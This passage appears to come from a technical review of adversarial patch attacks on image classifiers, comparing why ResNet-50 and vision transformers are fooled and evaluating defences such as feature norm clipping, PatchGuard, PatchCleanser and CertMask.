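The more concentrated the influence is, the larger the change at the patch has to be. Yu and colleagues measured a radius of 71 pixels for ResNet-50's effective receptive field and calculated that R should exceed 2.2. By the formula, this threshold corresponds to an s of about 6.3%, roughly three times the cell's share if the change were spread evenly. They tested the estimate with targeted patches covering 5% of the image, placed at random. It held for 99.2% of the images, and the largest feature norms clearly separated the patched images from the clean ones.

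The figure of 2.2 is an estimate, not a proven minimum. Real clean features don't all point exactly towards the right class, so the third assumption exaggerates what a patch has to overcome and makes the estimate too high. Real patches don't change every feature in the best direction, so the fourth assumption makes it too low. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither limit is usually reached, and rely on the estimate's agreement with their measurements. But that is a fairly lenient test, since the average R in the last layer was 3.39 and an estimate of 1.5 would also have passed. The measurements are better evidence for large norms than the formula is.

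Yu and colleagues also followed the patch's effect through the network. They argue that if the output of a convolutional layer has a peak at the patch, its input probably has one in about the same place, since each filter combines only neighbouring positions. ResNet-50 has four main stages, and at the end of each they compared the change at the patch with the average clean norm:

| End of stage | Average ratio R |
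|---|---:|
| First | 1.05 |
| Second | 1.80 |
| Third | 2.98 |
| Fourth (the last feature map) | 3.39 |

At the end of the first stage, the patch changes the features by about the length of an average feature. By the end of the fourth, the change is more than three times as long. The pattern begins as a strong but not exceptional local signal and evidently gains strength relative to the rest of the picture from layer to layer. The steps between stages aren't exactly comparable, because the figures for the earlier, finer maps are averages over the centre of the patch, not maximums. The same ratios for a photograph of a real toaster would have shown how much of this growth is peculiar to optimised patterns, but they aren't reported.

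The paper goes too far in claiming that a feature with a large norm can dominate the average whatever the other features are. This is true if the norm is large enough, but 3.39 is not enough under the paper's own assumptions. The changes have to add up to 34.6 average norms, and a single cell with a change of 3.39 supplies only about a tenth of this. At least 11 cells would have to change, even if all of them changed as strongly as the most affected one. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the clean features are not perfectly aligned with the right class. Even so, the numbers suggest that a strongly affected centre and many affected neighbours act together, rather than one cell outweighing the other 48.

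### Many cells change their answer

Xiang and colleagues reach a similar picture from the opposite side. They ask why patches are effective, and begin with the large receptive fields of ResNet-50. Their patches covered 3% of the image and only had to produce some wrong answer. They optimised a separate patch for each image at each of five random positions and counted the most successful attempt. Then they compared the local predictions, meaning the class with the highest local logit in each cell, before and after:

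| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong local predictions without patch | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions with patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Increase in percentage points | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final answers with patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

The network misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet images without any patch, so the patches cannot be responsible for all of the 99.9% in the ImageNet column. The increase of 24.5 points also understates how many cells changed, because it doesn't count cells that moved from one wrong class to another. Only 40.1% of the local predictions were correct without a patch, so the patches made at least 61% of the correct ones wrong. They did the same to at least 49% of the correct local predictions on ImageNette and 55% on CIFAR-10.

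ImageNette is the clearest case, because ResNet-50 classifies 99.6% of its images correctly without a patch. With the patch, an average of 43.6% of the cells still gave the right class, but the network classified only 0.9% of the images correctly. If only the number of cells mattered, many of the votes would have been close, and the right class should have won in more than 1% of the images. The size of the local logits must have made the difference.

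Xiang and colleagues plotted all local logits above 20 in the attacked ImageNet images and found that the patches tended to produce extremely large values for the wrong class. They conclude that the network is vulnerable because its large receptive field lets the patch affect many cells and its plain average doesn't limit extreme values. Their case study shows both effects in the same network but varies neither property, so we can't determine from it which matters more.

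### Wide spread with a strong centre

The two explanations seem to conflict. According to Yu and colleagues, a patch's influence is so concentrated that most features are largely unaffected. Xiang and colleagues stress that a small patch lies within the receptive field of most cells and can manipulate their predictions.

Much of the disagreement disappears when we express the distances in cells. The effective receptive field that Yu and colleagues measured has a radius of 71 pixels, so it covers about 15,800 pixels. The cells of ResNet-50 are 32 pixels apart, which makes this the area of about 15 cells. That is small compared with the full receptive field, but it is almost a third of the map. Xiang and colleagues found that wrong local predictions rose by 24.5 percentage points on ImageNet, which corresponds to 12 cells, and by 41.1 points on ImageNette, which corresponds to 20. A patch near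 the middle of the picture could affect 15 cells strongly and some others weakly, so these numbers are of the same order.

The two groups also measured different things, one the size of feature norms and the other the number of wrong local predictions. In a cell where banana leads by 0.3, a faint effect from a distant patch can change the prediction while barely changing the norm. A cell beside the patch might change a hundred times as much and still count as one wrong prediction. When margins are thin, a count of wrong predictions can therefore make the patch's reach look wide, even though most of the change in the features is close to the patch.

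Xiang and colleagues accept that influence is unequal. They note that a patch far from the centre of a cell's receptive field has little effect on that cell, and that a patch inside the field doesn't necessarily change the prediction. The remaining disagreement is mainly about emphasis, and the claim that most features are "not essentially affected" is the weaker side. If half of the correct local predictions are lost, the patch has had a considerable effect outside the few cells directly under it.

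The two sets of figures may differ partly because the studies used different kinds of patches. Yu and colleagues used universal patches with a fixed target, and their derivation depends on the patch having nearly the same effect on every image. Xiang and colleagues fitted each patch to one image and counted any wrong answer as a success. Such a patch can exploit that image's weak points, including cells where a rival class already scores almost as high as the leading one, so it may succeed with a smaller push spread over more cells.

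Large values also appear to occur with patches made for a single image. The local logits above 20 come from such patches. Yu and colleagues' remedy, which limits feature norms inside the network, also preserved much of the accuracy against single-image patches, although their derivation does not apply to them. They say that the reason it still works needs further investigation.

A direct comparison would map every cell's lead before and after the same patch is applied. Karjauv drew a map of this kind for one attacked image, but does not describe the perturbation as confined to a patch. The target class was "sombrero", and over 20 rounds of optimisation, more and more cells changed to "sombrero" until they outweighed the rest. A patch, by contrast, can change only the pixels in one region, so the cells around it must supply most of the change, and their logits must be large enough to make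 up for the cells that the patch barely affects.

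## Does the right answer return when one region's influence is limited?

If a patch overrides the rest of the image because its feature vectors are unusually long, shortening them should bring the right answer back. If it does so because it affects many local features, a network in which it can affect only a few should resist it better. Researchers have tested both ideas while looking for defences. Their results are also evidence about the cause, though some defences change more than one thing at once.

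### Shortening the longest features

Yu and colleagues added a step to the network that they call feature norm clipping. It shortens any feature vector that is much longer than the average in its map. If h is a feature vector, ‖h‖ its norm, and N the average norm over all positions, the new vector is

g = (h / ‖h‖) × min(‖h‖, α × N)

The first factor keeps the direction of h, and the second limits its length to α times the average length. Suppose 45 of the 49 vectors in a map have length 10 and the four at the patch have length 40. The average is about 12.4. If α is 1, clipping shortens the four long vectors to 12.4 and leaves the others alone, so the patch's share of the total length falls from 26% to 10%.

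Yu and colleagues inserted this step after every block of three trained networks. They did not retrain the filters, and only recalculated the statistics that the networks use to rescale their features. Then they optimised new universal patches against the altered networks, which gave the patches a chance to adapt. With α at 1.1 and patches made by Brown and colleagues' method, the accuracy on ImageNet was:

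| Network | Clean images | Clean images, with clipping | Patched images | Patched images, with clipping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

Patches made by Karmon and colleagues' method gave almost the same results. With clipping, ResNet-50's accuracy on patched images was about four fifths of its accuracy on clean ones. The filters stayed the same, so they must already have been able to extract enough evidence for the right class. Clipping lowered accuracy on clean images because it also shortens long vectors that belong to real objects.

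Accuracy under attack fell when Yu and colleagues clipped too few layers, even though they always clipped in the last block. This fits their finding that the patch's signal grows from layer to layer. By the last map, the patch has probably altered neighbouring features too, and clipping shortens their vectors without turning them back towards the banana.

An older alternative defence smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, on the assumption that patches contain such contrasts. When Yu and colleagues optimised patches with the smoothing in place in the same tests, ResNet-50 classified only 1.0% of the images correctly, so an effective patch evidently doesn't need strong contrast between neighbouring pixels.

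Clipping did not correct the label for a picture of chocolate sauce. Yu and colleagues say this is probably because the sauce has little texture and its features are already short. Clipping can shorten the patch's features towards the average, but it can't lengthen the object's. Patches fitted to a single image also lowered accuracy by 7.7 points more than universal patches did.

The recovery is good evidence that long features matter, but clipping may also make an effective patch harder to find. A clipped vector responds less to small changes in the pixels. Yu and colleagues count this as a sign that the patch has less influence, but the optimisation that produces a patch uses these same responses to determine how to change each pixel. The network scored 59.6% against one particular search for patches, and a better search could lower that score.

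### Fewer features within reach

A certified defence doesn't have this weakness. It comes with a proof that, for a given test image, no patch of a stated size can make the classifier's answer wrong, whatever the patch shows and wherever it lies. The guarantee also covers attacks not yet invented (*PatchDEMUX*, 2025). Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower limit on the share that the classifier would get right under any such attack, because an image without a proof isn't necessarily vulnerable.

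In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues obtained such proofs by limiting the number of local features that a patch can reach. They used BagNet-17, a relative of ResNet-50 that replaces many 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. These don't combine neighbouring positions, so the receptive field is 17 pixels wide instead of 483. The last feature map has 26 by 26 positions. A patch that covers 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image is about 32 pixels wide and can reach at most 6 by 6 of them, or 36 of 676.

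Limiting a patch's influence to 36 local features isn't enough if the network averages the results. If the other 640 features favour banana by an average of 2, toaster still wins with a lead of more than 35.6 in each of the 36. That is a large lead, but the architecture doesn't rule it out. Without a further safeguard, the certified accuracy on ImageNette was 0%, because the proof has to allow for arbitrarily large values. A real patch wouldn't necessarily succeed on every image.

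The safeguard is called robust masking. For each class, the program sets negative local logits to zero, finds the 6 by 6 window with the most evidence for that class, and discards it. It then adds up the remaining evidence and predicts the class with the highest total.

Suppose the positions outside the patch's reach give toaster a total of 100. If the patch adds 5,000, its window has the most evidence, so the program discards that window and leaves toaster with 100. If the patch adds only 40 and another window has 50, the program discards the other window and leaves toaster with 90. Toaster can't get above 100 in either case, and Xiang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the discarded window only partly overlaps the patch. Banana loses at most the evidence within the patch's reach and in one other window. If its remaining total exceeds every other class's limit wherever the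 patch is placed, no patch of that size can change the answer.

Masking raised certified accuracy on ImageNette from 0% to 86.7% for a patch covering 2% of the image, and lowered clean accuracy only from 95.5% to 95.0%. On the full ImageNet, PatchGuard reached 26.0% certified accuracy and 54.6% clean accuracy. Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the small receptive fields, since BagNet reaches only 56.5% without a defence, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50.

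An earlier defence capped a BagNet's local logits but still summed them all, and it certified only 7.1% of ImageNet images. Discarding suspicious evidence therefore seems to work better than capping it, although part of PatchGuard's advantage comes from a training method that makes images easier to certify. Yu and colleagues also tried robust masking on an ordinary ResNet-50, where a patch can affect every local feature, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 33.8%. So masking the last feature map helps even when receptive fields are large, but less than clipping throughout the network does.

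The effect of the receptive field is harder to isolate, because BagNet differs from ResNet-50 in more than receptive field size. Capping the local logits at 5 barely lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNette, but it lowered BagNet-17's by 8 points. Xiang and colleagues explain that a network with small receptive fields makes fewer correct local predictions, and these need large values to decide the answer. Replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet therefore changes both the reach of the patch and how the evidence is spread over the image.

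### Hiding part of the image

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides part of the image instead of changing the network, so it works with any classifier. For a patch 32 pixels wide, it uses 36 square masks positioned on a six-by-six grid. By the paper's formula, each mask is 64 pixels wide, and the masks overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

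In the first round, the network classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the answers are the same, the program returns that answer. Otherwise, it checks each minority answer in a second round. It takes the copy that produced the answer, adds each of the 36 masks in turn, and accepts the answer only if it never changes. If no minority answer passes, the program returns the majority answer.

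Suppose that the network gives the right label to the clean banana photograph with any two of the masks on it. Xiang and colleagues prove that no patch of the stated size can then change the final answer:

- One mask covers the patch completely. With this mask, the patched photograph is identical to the clean one, so the answer is "banana". The first round can therefore never agree on "toaster".
- If "toaster" is a minority answer, the patch must still be visible in the copy that produced it. One of the second masks covers the patch and brings back "banana", so "toaster" fails the check.
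- If "toaster" is the majority answer, "banana" is a minority answer. It comes from a copy in which the patch is hidden, so it stays the same with every second mask, passes the check and overrules the majority.

On ImageNet with a 2% patch, certified accuracy was 62.1% for a vision transformer and 53.0% for a version of ResNet-50. Clean accuracy was 83.9% and 81.6% respectively, each less than a percentage point below that of the same network without the defence.

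The proof depends only on the network's answers to clean images with masks, so certified accuracy also shows how often the network can classify an image correctly with parts of it hidden. ResNet-50 still classified more than half of the images correctly when any two of the square masks were applied, each with four times the area of the patch. Even for 3% patches, certified accuracy was 50.0%, although patches of that size had reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to almost zero in *PatchGuard*'s tests. For many images, then, the rest of the picture is enough for the right answer, and when a patch causes an error, the cause is almost certainly what the patch adds rather than the pixels it hides.

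However, the amount of spare evidence depends on what is hidden. Yang and colleagues fitted their grey rectangles to each image and fooled ResNet-50 every time, whereas PatchCleanser tests only pairs of squares from a fixed grid. A classifier can label an image correctly with any two of those squares hidden and still depend on several small details in different places.

The certified accuracy of the vision transformer fell to 46.1% for patches 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was also lower for two separate 1% patches (45.8%) than for a single 2% patch (63.2%).

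### When the hidden region contains the answer

A speed-limit sign contains much less redundant evidence of its class than most photographs of animals or furniture. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to a German dataset of road signs in 43 classes. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of the clean signs correctly, but its certified accuracy against patches covering 2.4% of the image was only 4.8%.

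The masks caused the problem. On a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with a single mask near the border, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. The central masks cover the digits, and without the digits the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. This network gave no certified answer for any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs with two masks, often with at least one near the centre, which raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0%. The defence was unchanged, but the network had learned to use whatever remained visible. The improvement is therefore little evidence of what the original network could have recognised behind a patch. The same caution applies to a lesser degree to PatchCleanser's own results, because it also fine-tunes its networks on images with missing squares, as Saxena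 and colleagues note.

The experiment also shows how far certified and measured accuracy can differ:

| ResNet-50 on road signs | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean images, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Patched images, without defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Patched images, with defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified | 4.8% | 60.0% |

Saxena and colleagues optimised the patches against the undefended network, so patches optimised against the defence itself could do more damage. With ordinary training, accuracy against the most damaging possible patch could lie between 4.8% and 74.6%, and the defence slightly reduced accuracy against the patches they tested. The gap can be narrower. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compared certified and measured results for three defences that detect patches, and found a much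 smaller gap on ImageNet than on road signs.

### Blurring what influences the answer most

PatchCleanser needs an upper limit on patch size to choose its masks. Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) tried to do without this limit in *Concept-Based Masking*. They used an existing method, CRAFT, to break a network's internal features into recurring components, which they call concepts, and ranked these by their influence on each class. For a new image, their defence takes the two most influential concepts for the predicted class, finds the 5% of pixels where each concept is most active, and blurs them.

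The test used ImageNette and a ResNet-50. Blurring restored the right answer on 94.4% of the images where a 1% patch had succeeded, 96.0% for 2% patches and 95.9% for 3% patches. Clean accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.9%.

The defence still restored the right answer in 52.1% of cases when it blurred only 1% of the pixels for each concept. At that setting it could alter at most 2% of the image, too little to cover a 3% patch. Damaging part of a patch may be enough to break its effect, which would fit the fragile patches that Karmon and colleagues described. But Mehrotra and colleagues don't report what happens when the same number of pixels is blurred at random, so it isn't clear how much the choice of concepts contributed.

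Mehrotra and colleagues also report that their defence, concept-based masking, did better than PatchCleanser, which restored 91.2% of the answers for 2% patches. But they ran PatchCleanser with three masks instead of six, which makes each mask larger and more likely to hide the object. With six, PatchCleanser's ResNet had a certified accuracy of 94.4% on ImageNette. The two figures come from different versions of the network and different selections of images, but 94.4% is a guaranteed minimum and is still higher than the measured 91.2%, which suggests that the comparison was unfavourable to PatchCleanser. Concept-based masking has no such guarantee, and Mehrotra and colleagues leave testing it against patches designed to evade it to future work.

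### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

PatchGuard's certified accuracy of 26.0% on ImageNet is now mainly of historical interest. The highest recent figures come from Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, who use one round of masking instead of two. For a single square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, the results of the three defences are:

| Defence | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
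|---|---|---:|---:|
| PatchGuard (2020) | BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | Vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask (2025) | ResNet-50 | 81.7% | 69.8% |
| CertMask (2025) | Vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Lyu and colleagues report 99.0% for the same patch size on ImageNette, an easier dataset. Their masks are 48 pixels wide and cover only one square at a time, so they hide less of the image from the network than PatchCleanser does.

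CertMask's 75.5% warrants more caution than PatchCleanser's 62.1%. CertMask arranges its masks so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. If the masked copies disagree and one class has exactly six votes, the program returns that class, assuming the votes come from the six copies without the patch. But the patch is visible in the other copies and can influence their answers. If the six patch-free copies gave "banana", exactly six of the others gave "toaster", and the rest were divided among further classes, "banana" and "toaster" would tie. The four theorems in the paper's main text concern how the masks cover the patch, and they don't rule out such a tie. PatchCleanser's proof also covers its rule for choosing the answer.

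All of these percentages also come from labelled test sets. PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image and its true label, and neither is available when a camera records a scene that may already contain a patch. A program could instead check whether all doubly masked copies agree with the unmasked image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check rejects every successfully patched image whose clean version would have passed. In the banana example, the classifier labels the unmasked image "toaster" but labels the copy in which a mask hides the patch "banana", so the check rejects the image.

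Their own defence compares copies with up to four masks and can certify some images that already contain a patch, provided there is only one and it doesn't exceed the assumed size. Zhou and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35.1% for such images on ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide. This is lower than the results in the table even though the setting is easier, since a 16-pixel patch has a quarter of the area of a 32-pixel one.

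## Does attention let one region take over a vision transformer?

ResNet-50 averages its local features with equal weight, but a vision transformer calculates new weights for every image, so a patch may be able to increase its own weight. Because the weights add up to 1, this would reduce the weight of everything else in the picture, including the banana.

### From tokens to weights

The standard vision transformer, ViT, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It multiplies each square's pixel values by learned weights to get a vector called an image token, then adds information about the square's position. It also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any square. The class token receives information from the image tokens, and the network calculates the logits from it after the last layer.

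The tokens exchange information through self-attention. Each attention layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The similarity score of tokens i and j is the dot product of the query of i and the key of j, divided by a constant:

Z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each query. The softmax function, which also turns logits into probabilities, then turns the scores into weights:

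α_ij = exp(Z_ij) / [exp(Z_i0) + exp(Z_i1) + … + exp(Z_i196)]

The layer multiplies each of the 197 values by its weight and adds up the results to update token i. A small fully connected network (an MLP) then processes each token separately. Each layer contains several sets of query, key and value matrices, called heads, and the larger models repeat the procedure in 12 or more layers.

Suppose a patch covers exactly one image token, and a query gives the other 196 tokens (195 image tokens and the class token) equal scores. If the score of the patched token is higher by s, its weight is exp(s) / [exp(s) + 196]:

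| Score advantage | Weight of the patched token | Combined weight of the other 196 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 22% | 78% |
| 5.28 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 94% | 6% |

A token with an advantage of 8 gets 94% of the attention weight. Dividing every score by 2 before the softmax halves this advantage and cuts the token's weight to 22%. The divisor is called the temperature.

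### Two architectures with the same training

Comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks are often unfair because the networks differ in training as well as architecture. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) therefore trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size, with the same settings. They took images that both networks classified correctly, changed one or more squares of 16 by 16 pixels in each, and counted how often each network then misclassified them. They optimised the adversarial squares for each image and aligned them with DeiT's tokens. For comparison, they applied 15 types of ordinary image damage, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen squares.

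| Squares changed | ResNet-50 wrong | DeiT-small wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |
| 96 naturally corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| All 196 naturally corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |

An adversarial square covering 0.5% of the image fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50. When the square had to produce one particular wrong class, it succeeded 24.9% of the time on DeiT-small and 7.4% on ResNet-50. But ordinary damage to half of the image fooled DeiT-small less than half as often as ResNet-50.

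Attention could produce both results, because its weights depend on what the tokens contain. A badly corrupted square may have a key that matches few queries, so it gets little weight and the intact squares supply most of the information. ResNet-50 can't lower the weight of a corrupted region in its final average. In a transformer, though, the right content can also raise a square's weight, and an optimisation can search for that content. Gu and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers to estimate how much each square feeds into the class token. They found that corrupted squares on the object had less weight than before, and adversarial squares had more.

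Results from two other architectures provide further support. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into squares but has no attention, and one adversarial square fooled it in 31.4% of cases, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, was about as robust to the patches as convolutional networks were. These networks differ from DeiT in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

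Gu and colleagues then applied a temperature above 1 in the softmax, a method they call smoothed attention. It made DeiT more robust at several temperatures and rarely lowered clean accuracy much, but it hardly helped Swin.

They take the improvement as confirmation that attention causes the vulnerability. The improvement does suggest that patched tokens had more weight than average, since smoothing would otherwise not have reduced their influence. But it doesn't show that the patch raised their weight, because some tokens get a large weight in clean images too. The derivation behind smoothed attention also leaves out any harm that the patch does through its own value, because it compares the weights before and after the attack while holding the token vectors fixed.

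Gu and colleagues also found that patches fooled the transformers about equally often at every position. Patches fooled the ResNets most often when placed near the centre, even in images whose objects were in the corners. This is consistent with pixels near the centre having more influence in a convolutional network, whereas attention can connect any two squares directly.

### One key among many queries

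A patch changes the key of its own token, but the attention scores also depend on the queries of the other 196 tokens, which the patch doesn't control in the first layer. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found in *Give Me Your Attention* that the queries in trained transformers can form a cluster, with the keys in another cluster some distance away. When they do, a patch can raise its score for most of the queries at once by moving its key towards their cluster.

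A simplified case with two numbers per vector and no divisor √d shows the effect. Let the queries lie around (4, 1) and the ordinary keys at (−1, 0). For a query at (4, 1), each ordinary key scores −4. If the patch moves its key to (1, 0), that key scores 4, an advantage of 8, and gets 94% of the weight. For a query at (3.5, 2), its advantage is 7 and it still gets 85%. The same patch key works for many queries because they all point in roughly the same direction.

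In simulations, Lovisotto and colleagues found that a smaller change was enough when the vectors had more entries, when the query and key matrices had larger weights, and when the inputs' average was further from zero. Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined query and key matrices could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 before training and 61 afterwards.

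Yet an ordinary optimisation may make little use of this weakness. In the example with 196 equal tokens, raising the score advantage from 0 to 1 increases the patched token's weight by only 0.9 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds 24. An optimisation that follows small improvements therefore gains little at first from moving in that direction. Lovisotto and colleagues measured how a small change to the tokens affects the output of an attention layer, and found that the effect through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than through the values. They conclude that ordinary patches act mainly through their values.

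That conclusion is in some tension with the account by Gu and colleagues, whose patches came from an ordinary optimisation. However, the measurement was for a natural image and doesn't describe a finished patch. Over the 10,000 optimisation steps that Gu and colleagues allowed, small changes in the scores could still move the patched token into the steep part of the softmax.

To test the weakness directly, Lovisotto and colleagues optimised patches for high similarity scores as well as for a wrong answer. Each patch covered one token in the top left corner. The table gives the accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the better of their two optimisation methods and with the objective that targets the class token's query:

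| Network | Clean | Patch optimised for a wrong answer | Patch also optimised for attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | n/a |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The attention objective clearly helped against ViT-B on the larger images, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the picture, but it made much less difference against DeiT-B. Improving the optimisation method alone had already lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 36.0% to 16.8%. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's corner position favours ResNet-50 in this comparison.

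### High weight without a wrong answer

A token's effect on the answer depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. If the patched token in the example had a value vector of zero, a weight of 94% would shrink the other tokens' contributions but add no evidence for a toaster. The update would still point in the direction set by the banana and its surroundings.

Something similar seems to happen in ordinary images. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) examines tokens with unusually large norms, which appear mostly in uniform areas such as plain background and strongly attract the class token's attention. The networks still classify such images. In the model examined, the large norms arose in the MLPs and the high attention followed. Fewer than ten MLP neurons were consistently very active for these tokens. Some newer transformers have extra tokens, called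 registers, to attract this attention instead. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), registers move the concentration of attention away from the background but don't remove it.

An attention map that highlights the patch is therefore weak evidence of how the patch works. For perturbations spread over the whole image, *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the effects spread earlier and more strongly in the MLPs than in the attention blocks. It is still unclear whether the same is true of a patch, because its disturbance starts in one place and has to reach the class token through attention.

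### When the ranking of the architectures changes

Transformers aren't more vulnerable to every change within a square. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, varied how many pixels of a square they altered and by how much. They attacked the square with the greatest influence on the other tokens in DeiT-S (another name for DeiT-small), and the most sensitive square in ResNet-50. These are the accuracies that remained:

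| Change within one square | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| About 25 pixels, any strength | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| Almost all 256 pixels, any strength | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| Every colour value, by at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| Every colour value, by at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| Every colour value, no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 to sparse or faint changes, but less robust to dense and strong ones. Concentration also mattered. When the altered pixels made up 0.5% of the image but could be anywhere in it, accuracy was 3.6% for DeiT-S and 0.2% for ResNet-50. Fu and colleagues conclude that the density and strength of the change within a square largely determine which architecture is more robust. The softmax is a plausible reason, since a weak change may not move a key far enough to gain much attention weight.

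The reversal for faint changes may not come from the architectures, though. Gu and colleagues tested changes to one square under a similar limit and found the transformer more vulnerable, with fooling rates of 11.2% for DeiT-tiny and 2.9% for ResNet-18. Their networks had been trained the same way, whereas Fu and colleagues used published versions that had been trained differently.

Under a stronger attack, the gap between DeiT-S, a transformer, and ResNet-50 almost disappears because both misclassify nearly every image. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, searched over many positions of a single 16 by 16 patch and optimised the most promising ones for longer. On 1,000 images, accuracy fell to 0% for DeiT-S, 1.2% for ResNet-50 and 4.1% for XCiT-S, a transformer with a different form of attention and some convolutional layers.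 They also cite an earlier comparison by Bai and colleagues, in which transformers and ResNets with similar training were about equally robust to patches.

In the corner test by Lovisotto and colleagues, Croce and Hein reduced DeiT-B's accuracy from 13.1% to 0%. Their optimisation used only the class scores, so a patch can take over this network without being optimised to target attention. The differences between architectures in the earlier studies partly reflect how hard it is to find a good patch. Gu and colleagues' figures support this, since successful patches needed an average of 65 steps for DeiT-tiny and 342 for ResNet-18.

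### Patches that don't fit the token grid

Most of these patches exactly cover the square of pixels that becomes one token, which a sticker in a real scene would rarely do. Alignment matters because the network learns a separate weight for each pixel position in a square. If a patch moves by one pixel, almost all of its pixels stay in the same square, but they are multiplied by different weights and produce a different token.

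When Gu and colleagues moved finished patches by one pixel, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to about 0.3%. When they moved the patches exactly 16 pixels, to the next square, it fell to 8%. They describe the patches as still highly effective after a 16-pixel shift, which is more accurate for DeiT-tiny, where the rate fell from 63.3% to about 29%. On ResNet-50, the rate was below 0.5% after every shift.

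Patches can adapt to misalignment with the token grid if they are optimised at misaligned positions. Patches optimised at random positions, where they could overlap several tokens, had a fooling rate of 47.9% on DeiT-small. Croce and Hein tested patches centred on the corners where four tokens meet, so that each patch covered a quarter of each token. Aligned patches produced a larger margin in favour of a wrong class, but both kinds reduced DeiT-small's accuracy to zero.

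A patch for a real scene also has to work on many images. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, produced universal patches with a fixed target class that work at any position. They had to be much larger than one token:

| Patch width | Share of the image | ViT-B | ViT-L | Swin-B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
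| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Each network's percentage is the share of images it assigned to the target class. An 80-pixel patch always covers at least 16 whole tokens in ViT, so misalignment affects only the tokens along its border. The patch sizes are close to the 10% of the image that Brown and colleagues' universal patches needed on convolutional networks. A patch covering a single token can take over a transformer when its maker knows the image and the position, but Shao's results provide no evidence that transformers are unusually easy to fool with a universal patch.

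Swin's small attention windows seemed to protect it from patches the size of one ViT token, but the 48-pixel patch succeeded far more often on Swin than on ViT-B, which complicates that explanation. A larger patch can fill most of a window, which may leave few unaffected tokens there to compete with it.

### Newer transformers and vision-language models

Recent transformers remain vulnerable to patches, but the degree varies widely even within one architecture. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) used methods developed for convolutional networks to make realistic-looking patches, and tested them on four transformers that decide whether an image shows a person. All four divide the image into 16-pixel squares and are about the same size. The attack success rate was 40.0% for a ViT pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, 66.4% for another ViT, 65.2% for DINOv3 and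 99.97% for the original DINO. Because the architectures are nearly the same, much of this variation probably comes from pretraining. A classifier with two possible answers is also easier to attack than one with 1,000.

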